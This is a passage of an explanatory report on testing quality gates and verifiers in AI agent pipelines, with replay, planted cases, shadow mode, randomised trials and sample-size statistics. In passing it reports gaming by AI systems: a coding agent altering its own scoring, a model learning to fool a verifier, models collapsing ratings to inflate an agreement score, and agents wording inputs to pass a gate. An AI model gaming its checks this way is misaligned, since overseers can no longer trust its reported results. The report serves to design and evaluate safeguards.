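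A score can also fall because the test has become harder. At Maiorano's company, the question bank grew from 59 questions to as many as 133 over the four weeks, with more trick questions and more attempts to provoke unsafe replies. Task success was almost always 100 per cent at first, but later fell as low as 91.5. Maiorano attributes the decline to the harder questions. That is plausible, but the assistant was changing at the same time. Running the original 59 questions on an early build and a late one would show whether the assistant itself had got worse. In Oak's tennis project, the score fell back to about its starting level when he protected the evaluator, because much of the earlier gain was not real.

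Counts of problems are especially easy to misread because they depend both on how many problems exist and on how thoroughly someone looks. In the first of Carbowitz and Kumar's two experiments, the number of security issues found rose from 1.75 to 4.75 as they added validation, which they took as a sign of better detection. In the second, adding a human reviewer lowered the number from 2.5 to 1.25, which they took as a sign of safer software. Either reading could be right, but telling whether the software or the detection had changed would require the same outside inspection of every finished program.

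To tell a harmless fall in scores from a real decline in quality, a pipeline's owner needs an outcome measure that neither the gate nor the producer can influence. The measure has to cover everything the pipeline attempted, including work the gate rejected. For the research system, someone could trace every number in every paper to the experiment's original records and count the sound papers per ten attempted. If acceptances fall but the number of sound papers holds steady or rises, the gate is removing work that should not have passed. If both fall, the gate is probably discarding good work or leading the producer to spoil it.

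The measure used to check a gate should be independent of both the producer and the gate. Park and Choi's agent could not alter the simulator, but the simulator was also the gate, so its count could not reveal what the gate had missed. That would require a different figure, such as how many of the new users were still active a month later. A second opinion from an LLM judge may not be independent enough either. Im found that judges passed conversations that the company's database showed to be failures.

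### What separated the helpful gates from the harmful ones

The most consistent difference is whether the gate had relevant evidence that the producer lacked or had not used. Vestrum's gate replayed recorded observations, and the optimiser in VERSE could watch its drafts run, but Im's verifier saw less of the record than the agent it was checking. One optimiser in VERSE ran its drafts and still got worse because it never tested them on tasks that already worked. Tao and colleagues' repair agent also did worse when it worked from faulty tests. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, however, Claude fixed most of Codex's faulty programs just by reading them. A check needs evidence about the particular error and any damage a correction might do, and a capable reader can sometimes find that evidence in the work itself.

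A gate's benefit also depends on how many bad changes there are to catch. More than half of the changes in Park and Choi's experiment were unhelpful, and in VERSE only 17 of 170 trials of draft edits showed that the draft had fixed a task it was meant to fix. A gate that refuses most proposals can do well under those conditions. Im's retail agents made so few forbidden changes that the gates had little to prevent. But a high error rate doesn't guarantee a benefit. The airline agents made far more forbidden changes, and the gates brought no clear improvement there either.

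Several of the helpful gates had a working version to fall back on. In VACE, a refused revision left the old harness in place, whereas the auditors that Vestrum dropped replaced correct answers. In an early version of Park and Choi's experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and the choice of gate made no clear difference to the final number of sign-ups. Restoring the old version limits the harm from a false rejection but not from a false pass. The stronger model in the same study also had a good version to return to, but its results still got worse because it accepted harmful changes. In Shawn's experiments, a loop that restored the old version after every failed edit also kept many useless edits.

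The evidence on the timing of checks is weaker. Vestrum's early checks did better than its final auditors, and a flaw in a plan can spoil everything built on it. But the gate in VACE judged complete revisions, Maiorano's judged complete builds, and both had some success. Even in Vestrum, an auditor that looked only at final answers to questions about counts and states repaired six answers and broke four. During development, Parashar and colleagues came closest to a direct test by trying the LoCoMo evidence check at three points in the process. The score was 0.796 when the check ran where the agent merges its evidence, and between 0.763 and 0.770 at the other two points, but the three versions also routed questions differently.

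## How to test a gate before relying on it

The conditions that make a gate helpful differ between pipelines, so another team's results are a poor guide and owners have to test the gate on their own work. The tests that take the least effort come first, because they can rule out a bad gate before it affects anything live.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past outputs | Which outputs the gate would have refused | What the producer would have done next |
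| Planted cases | Error rates on cases whose quality is known | How common such cases are in real work |
| Shadow mode | Verdicts, costs and breakdowns on current work | The effect of acting on the verdicts |
| Random switching | The gate's effect on results, including the producer's response | Adaptation that takes longer than the test |

### Name the failure and choose an outcome

Before any of these steps, the owner writes down the failure the gate should prevent, in terms someone could count. For the shop, "patches that break the checkout" would do, but "bad patches" is too vague. The owner also chooses the independent outcome measure, such as the share of reported bugs that are still fixed a month later.

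Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how misleading a gate's own count can be. They gave models warnings from static analysers, programs that search code for risky patterns without running it. On one set of tasks, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided models. When the researchers measured security with a separate LLM judge, which they had validated against human labels, they found a significant gain in only 2 of the 12.

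The measure also has to cover whether the output still works. In another benchmark by Lunghi and colleagues, the models wrote web servers that had to accept connections from any address, a setting that an analyser rule flags as risky. When a model followed the warning, nothing could reach the server, so both the functional tests and the simulated attacks failed. A count of successful attacks alone would have shown an improvement, so they counted programs that were both working and secure.

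People can also provide an independent measure. In METR's study of agents' patches, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches and gave a main reason for each one they would send back.

It helps to decide at this stage how much harm a bad output does relative to the good a sound one does. The shop's gate is worth using only if that ratio is above two-thirds, so an owner who chose the ratio after seeing the results could justify either using the gate or leaving it out.

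### Replay the gate on past outputs

A replay runs the gate on stored outputs and compares its verdicts with what happened to those outputs. Dutch AI Agency's *We built a CI gate for our outbound* (2026) describes a replay that took about an hour. The agency is a small system of AI agents that looks for customers by replying to posts on the social network Farcaster. Its gate checked that the recipient was the founder of the product under discussion, that the post named a concrete problem, that the post was less than six hours old, and that the reply addressed the problem in the recipient's own words.

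The gate passed all 20 of its tests. Before switching it on, the agency ran the seven replies it had sent in the previous two days through the gate. The gate would have blocked the only successful one, which had led a company founder to ask for a 15-minute call. The founder's post had described a problem as hard and existing tools as not enough, but the gate checked for words common in bug reports, such as "broken" and "blocker". One of the 20 tests imitated this founder's posts, but the agency had written it from memory.

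The gate classified five of the seven replies correctly, but a gate that refused all seven would have got six right. The gate would have let through only one reply, which had received no response, and stopped the only one that had succeeded.

The agency then added the missing phrases to the word list, which raised the result to six out of seven. This is weak evidence for the new version, because the agency had changed the list to fit one of the seven cases. The sample also has only one good message, which is too few to estimate how often the gate rejects good messages. A gate that rejected half of them would still have an even chance of passing that one. The agency acknowledges that the sample is small and says the point is the replay itself. The next test should use messages that nobody had read when the list was written.

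Replays often have two other weaknesses. The first is that some inputs have to be reconstructed after the outcome is known. The agency already knew which reply had worked when it reconstructed some of the gate's inputs, including its own description of each post. The second is that a log covers only what the old pipeline did. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, says developers' responses to its automated code reviewer show which comments they accepted or rejected, but not which bugs the reviewer missed or where it was right not to comment.

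DoorDash built a replay set of 105 past pull requests. It included some with almost nothing wrong, to test for false alarms, and others that had later been reverted or urgently patched, to test whether the reviewer would have caught the fault. Developers' labels were unreliable because the developers had missed valid problems and accepted weak comments. Where those labels, the original findings and an LLM judge disagreed, the team re-examined the evidence and decided by hand.

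A gate made of fixed rules will give the same verdict on an action in a replay as it would live. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) relies on this to test its checker on finished records. An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same case, so it needs several runs on each one. With either kind of gate, the record can't show what would have happened after the first refusal, because a live agent would then have tried something else or given up.

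### Plant known good and known bad cases

Past outputs may include few failures, or few labelled ones, so the owner can add cases whose quality is known. The share of good cases the gate rejects and the share of bad cases it passes estimate its two error rates. *Policy-Invisible Violations* uses 60 good cases and 60 bad ones.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of how often a gate rejects good cases. If a gate rejects none of n good cases, its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 15 per cent for 20 cases and 3 per cent for 100. Measuring a rate of around 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 good cases.

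Test cases that a repair loop should leave unchanged are easy to make. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct fixes for 200 real bug reports, then gave the reports to coding agents. The right response was to leave the program alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

The pipeline's own past failures are the obvious source of bad cases. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an "observer" that reads what an AI system sends its user and looks for internal errors presented as real content. In one past failure, the system had turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The observer's fixed rules caught all six past failures in the test and raised no false alarms on four sound reports. They missed all four examples of failure types they weren't designed for, so testing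 only on past failures would have made the observer look much better than it was. Four sound reports are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as about 50 per cent.

Wu then disabled the rule responsible for each of the six catches and confirmed that the failure got through, which showed that the rule had been stopping it. Wu had reason to be careful, because 67 checks in the same system had once run for months while executing only empty text.

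Planted cases don't show how often the producer's outputs are good or bad in practice, so the owner has to estimate its success rate from a random sample of its current work. Together, the three rates give the expected effect of filtering, but not the effect of repairs or of any change in the producer's behaviour.

### Run it in shadow mode

The next step is to run the gate in shadow mode, on current work but without acting on its outputs. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) includes this step in its design, running each new configuration alongside the live one before promoting it.

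Wu's observer made a systematic mistake on its first run in shadow mode. Its rule for detecting repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten of the system's sources repeat for good reason. Outside shadow mode, this mistake would have lowered quality scores and alerted a person every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

Before reading the data from those days, Wu had written down three conditions for switching the observer on. It had to have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, use almost no resources on quiet days, and have either caught something real or stayed silent throughout. The observer qualified by staying silent. Wu then checked the switch itself and found that it did nothing, because the program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the setting. Even after the repair, the observer's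 verdicts on the first day reached the scoring step too late to count, although the daily report showed them as affecting the scores. An owner can catch this kind of fault by sending a known bad case through just after switching the gate on and checking that the pipeline stops it.

The observer raised no alarms over the next 12 recorded days. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a period as no evidence either way, so the paper lists the observer's accuracy in live use as undefined. A period without alarms can mean that there were no problems to catch or that the gate can't catch the ones that occurred.

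Shadow mode might have revealed the verifier's errors in Im's customer-service experiment, if someone had compared its refusals with the full conversations. But an agent in shadow mode never learns that a check has refused its work, so only a live test can show whether refusals would lead it to abandon a valid request, invent a result or tailor its writing to the judge.

### Switch it on for randomly chosen tasks

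In a live test, a random draw decides for each task whether the gate is on. Without random assignment, gated and ungated work may differ for other reasons. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a set of scripts that AI agents used to turn specifications into finished programs. After each failure, the agents wrote a rule for avoiding it. The same failure was recorded again for 5 of the 55 rules that named an automated check, and for none of the 49 that were only written advice.

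This could happen even if checks work better than advice, because people may well write checks for the failures they see most often. A failure that would occur ten times a week still happens twice with a check that prevents 80 per cent of occurrences, while one that would occur once a week happens 0.8 times with advice that prevents only 20 per cent. Zhang concludes that the data can't distinguish between checks being less effective and checks being written for more frequent failures.

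Each group's results include every task assigned to it, even those where the gate left nothing to deliver. If agents carry lessons from one task to the next, or share a program, the gate can also affect tasks where it is off. The owner should then randomise larger units, such as whole projects or weeks.

The test has to last long enough for the producer to adapt. The fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues used in training looked sound for about 450 rounds before the model learned to fool it, so a 400-round test would have missed the problem. An agent that reads the gate's feedback may adapt within a few attempts, while one whose instructions the owner revises each month may take several months.

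The owner also decides in advance how long the test will run and what result would lead them to remove the gate. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of long-term memory in agents, required an overall improvement of at least 10 percentage points and a drop in accuracy of no more than 3 points on any type of task. The overall improvement was 8.8 points, far more than chance could explain, but accuracy at applying users' preferences fell by 6 points. The paper reports that the design did not meet its threshold.

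A rule for removing a gate is only useful if the test includes enough cases. Dutch AI Agency decided to reconsider its gate if the next six gated replies brought fewer than two responses. If the gate had no effect and one in seven replies continued to get a response, the gate would pass this test 21 per cent of the time, and if the gate doubled the response rate, it would fail 45 per cent of the time. The rule also doesn't count messages that the gate blocked, so it could favour a gate that let almost nothing through.

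A change can pass a gate without improving results, so its effect still needs to be measured. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) ran a planned experiment on 880 pull requests. After every ten, one agent proposed changes to the pipeline's written rules, and a second agent, the Notary, decided which to admit based on the evidence given for them. Zhang reports that the Notary admitted 55 of the 89 proposed changes, but results on held-out work did not improve. Heander and colleagues argue that a pipeline should keep or retire each rule according to its measured effect.

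### Reading a result of 17 against 4

Im's retail results with GPT-4.1 show how easily a small test can mislead. The test used 40 tasks with three runs each, which gave 120 pairs of conversations with and without the gates. In 17 pairs, only the conversation without the gates succeeded, and in 4, only the one with them did. The other 99 pairs had matching outcomes, so they don't help show which setting was better.

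If the gates made no difference, each of the 21 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The simplest test, called a sign test, counts the ways in which 21 tosses can give four or fewer heads, doubles the figure to allow for a split in the other direction, and divides by the number of possible sequences:

2 × (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 + 5,985) / 2^21 ≈ 0.007

A split this uneven would then occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, which looks like strong evidence that the gates did harm.

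The pairs aren't independent, because if the verifier isn't given an order's status on one task, it will probably reject all three runs. Im therefore compared whole tasks, subtracting the number of successes with the gates from the number without them to get a difference between −3 and 3 for each task. The differences over the 40 tasks add up to 13. Im then randomly flipped or kept the sign of each difference, repeated this 20,000 times, and found a total at least as far from zero as 13 in about 3 per cent of cases (p = 0.030).

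An invented example shows why the figure rises. Suppose the 17 losses came from six tasks (five that lost three times and one that lost twice) and the 4 gains came from two tasks that gained twice each. There would be eight coin tosses instead of 21, and p would be about 0.09.

Im also ran eight tests, one for each of two outcomes in four combinations of business and model. If the gates had no effect, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would give a p-value of 0.030 or less is about 22 per cent. The Holm correction, which Im used, allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. That gives 0.240, which is no longer significant.

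The gates may have done harm even though the corrected p-value was 0.240. The net loss was 13 successes in 120, or 10.8 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 1 to 21 points calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.030. The experiment was too small to tell a trivial loss from a serious one. An owner who had chosen this outcome and this agent in advance would have only one test to report, and could use 0.030 without correction.

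### How many tasks a test needs

The number of paired tasks depends on two quantities. One is δ, the smallest net change in the success rate that would matter. The other is d, the share of tasks that come out differently with and without the gate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent level, the number is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the bell-curve values for those two percentages.

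| Share of tasks with different outcomes (d) | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 310 | 1,960 |
| 17.5% (as in Im's retail result) | 140 | 550 | 3,430 |
| 30% | 240 | 940 | 5,890 |

Halving the effect you want to detect quadruples the number of tasks you need. At 17.5 per cent, 100 tasks would detect only a change of about 12 percentage points or more.

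The owner can estimate d by running the pipeline twice without the gate. Im ran a similar comparison to check that the software holding the gates did not itself affect the agent. On 50 airline tasks, the standard agent and the same agent inside that software, with every gate off, both averaged 0.36. But seven tasks succeeded only with the standard agent and another seven only with the agent inside the software, so d was 28 per cent even with no gate running. At that level, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 880 tasks.

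These figures assume that each pair is a separate task. Repeated runs of one task add less information. Comparing the sign test's p-value of 0.007 with Im's 0.030 suggests that the 120 pairs gave only about as much information as 80 separate tasks. Correcting for eight statistical tests instead of one raises the number of pairs needed by about 60 per cent.

Pairing is possible only if each task can run both with and without the gate, as in a simulation or on a copy of the software. A real customer can be served only once, so a live test has to compare separate groups, and it needs about 1,100 tasks in each to detect a fall in the success rate from 80 to 75 per cent. A small business may never have that many. It can still use a live test to watch for large losses, but it has to judge smaller effects mostly from replay and planted cases.

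### Design practices and the evidence for them

Tests often reveal faults that a different design would have avoided. Controlled comparisons support some of the following practices, while others are based on a single project's experience.

A pipeline should sort a checker's messages before acting on them. Chaves and colleagues adopted this step after repairs based on false errors had damaged correct steps. Telling a model to use its judgement may not be enough. In their web server experiment, Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task ahead of the analyser's advice, but the models still removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases.

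Leaving the sorting to a language model risks losing real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compared ways of dismissing false alarms among 200 warnings about Android software, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. The paper's own system had the model pick out the relevant code and left the decision to a precise analyser. It dismissed no real bugs and removed about half or more of the false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 points lower than that of the methods that let GPT-5.5 decide, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a method that dismissed real bugs.

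A fixer should be allowed to make no change. Softer instructions removed the worst damage in Imbue's review pipeline, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested a similar change. When they told agents to reproduce the bug first and to make no change if it was already fixed, the share that correctly left the program alone rose from 65 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5 to 88.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling them only to reproduce the bug did not help. But on 150 other tasks, where an earlier patch had not properly fixed the bug, permission to make no change raised the share of cases in which the agent wrongly did nothing from 71 to 81 per cent for Sonnet and from 77 to 94 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. A fixer's test set therefore needs both finished and half-finished work.

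A gate should accept a repair only if nothing gets worse. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), which checks repairs to the files that configure cloud computers, counts a repair as successful only if the file is still valid, the original problem is gone and no new problem has appeared. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recommends running both the security tests and the ordinary functional tests after every attempt. With security tests alone, a repair that removed a weakness by disabling the feature would pass. Both papers give sound reasons for the rule, but neither measures what happens without it.

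A gate should see the full evidence. Im's verifier failed because a program had shortened its input. Im later found the same kind of fault in the software that prepared conversations for the human annotators, and fixed it before the labelling began. The evidence should also come directly from the source. Dutch AI Agency's first gate read an agent's description of a post, so the agent could get a message through by wording the description to pass. The next version could read the post itself.

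The evaluator should be out of the producer's reach. Oak had to do this after his coding agent changed the scoring of tennis predictions. Imbue hid the tests from the fixer and scored each patch in a fresh copy of the project, so nothing the fixer left behind could affect the result. It also ran the tests four times and used the lowest score, to keep a patch from passing by luck. If the producer can see its scores, reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, as the Ladder does, gives the producer less to exploit.

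Gates should change only between runs, because scores from before and after a mid-run change aren't comparable, and the producer may have influenced the change. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) used a loop to improve the instructions that three models followed to rate quotations from scientific articles. The loop kept an edit only if agreement with an expert's ratings rose and three other measures did not fall past set limits. An expert could revise these gates, but only between sessions.

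One of the gates came from such a review. An earlier version had scored 0.81 for agreement on held-out quotations, but the models had achieved this by giving almost every quotation the middle rating of its category. The expert added a check against this, and the final version scored 0.76 with ratings that used the full scale. No automatic rule based on the agreement score would have caught the problem, because the shortcut raised that score. This is a single project with one expert's labels, so it illustrates the practice but doesn't measure its benefit.

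### Test the gate as software

A gate is a program and can have bugs. Zhang's software factory merged an agent's work only after a second model had approved it and every automated test had passed. Over 20 days in November 2026, Zhang recorded ten defects in the scripts and prompts that made these decisions. The factory's own test suites found none of them. A separate agent, assigned to test the factory from the outside, found eight, all in versions that had passed those suites. A production run and an earlier acceptance test revealed the other two.

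Some of the defects let bad work through. One gate checked that each required test was present by looking for its identifier, so it counted a test as present even if the identifier appeared only in a comment. Another mishandled blank spaces in a verdict, so a "pass" could hide defects that were still open. Others blocked good work. Windows-style line endings made one gate report 15 of 16 required tests as missing. Fixing one defect created another that left tasks with no changes waiting forever.

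Zhang recommends that someone other than the gate's author test it on lists with more than one item and on text with stray spaces and different line endings. The count comes from one operator and six related projects, and nobody checked Zhang's record of who found what. The list of defects may also leave out those that the test suites caught while the gates were being written, which would make the suites look less effective than they were.

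Wu found a similar problem in the checks around the observer. A scan for leaked passwords printed the same reassuring line whether it found nothing or failed to run, and a check on an audit log reported no problem after the whole log had been deleted. An alert for a total failure of the language model searched for a phrase that the program never wrote, but its test passed because the test supplied the phrase. The owner can find faults like these by deliberately deleting the gate's input or stopping the gate midway, then seeing whether it reports an error.

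### Review what only the gate catches

After the gate goes live, someone should regularly list the failures that only it stopped, as Meiklejohn did before removing the permit gate. The same applies to people who act as gates. In Zhang's factory, a person had to approve every change that the agents proposed to the factory itself. Of 88 proposals from the projects that delivered work, the person had applied 36 and rejected none, and the other 52 were still waiting. So far that gate had only delayed changes, though agents might have proposed worse ones without it.

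The review should also include a sample of what the gate refused, because a gate can start to fail even if no one has changed it. In September 2026 a quality gate in Wu's system discarded a correct report and sent the user only an alert. The gate compared the number of rated items with the number of inputs, but that ratio had been meaningless since the report's format changed four months earlier. Rerunning the planted cases after every change to the producer, its output format or the gate would catch many such faults before the gate discards good work.
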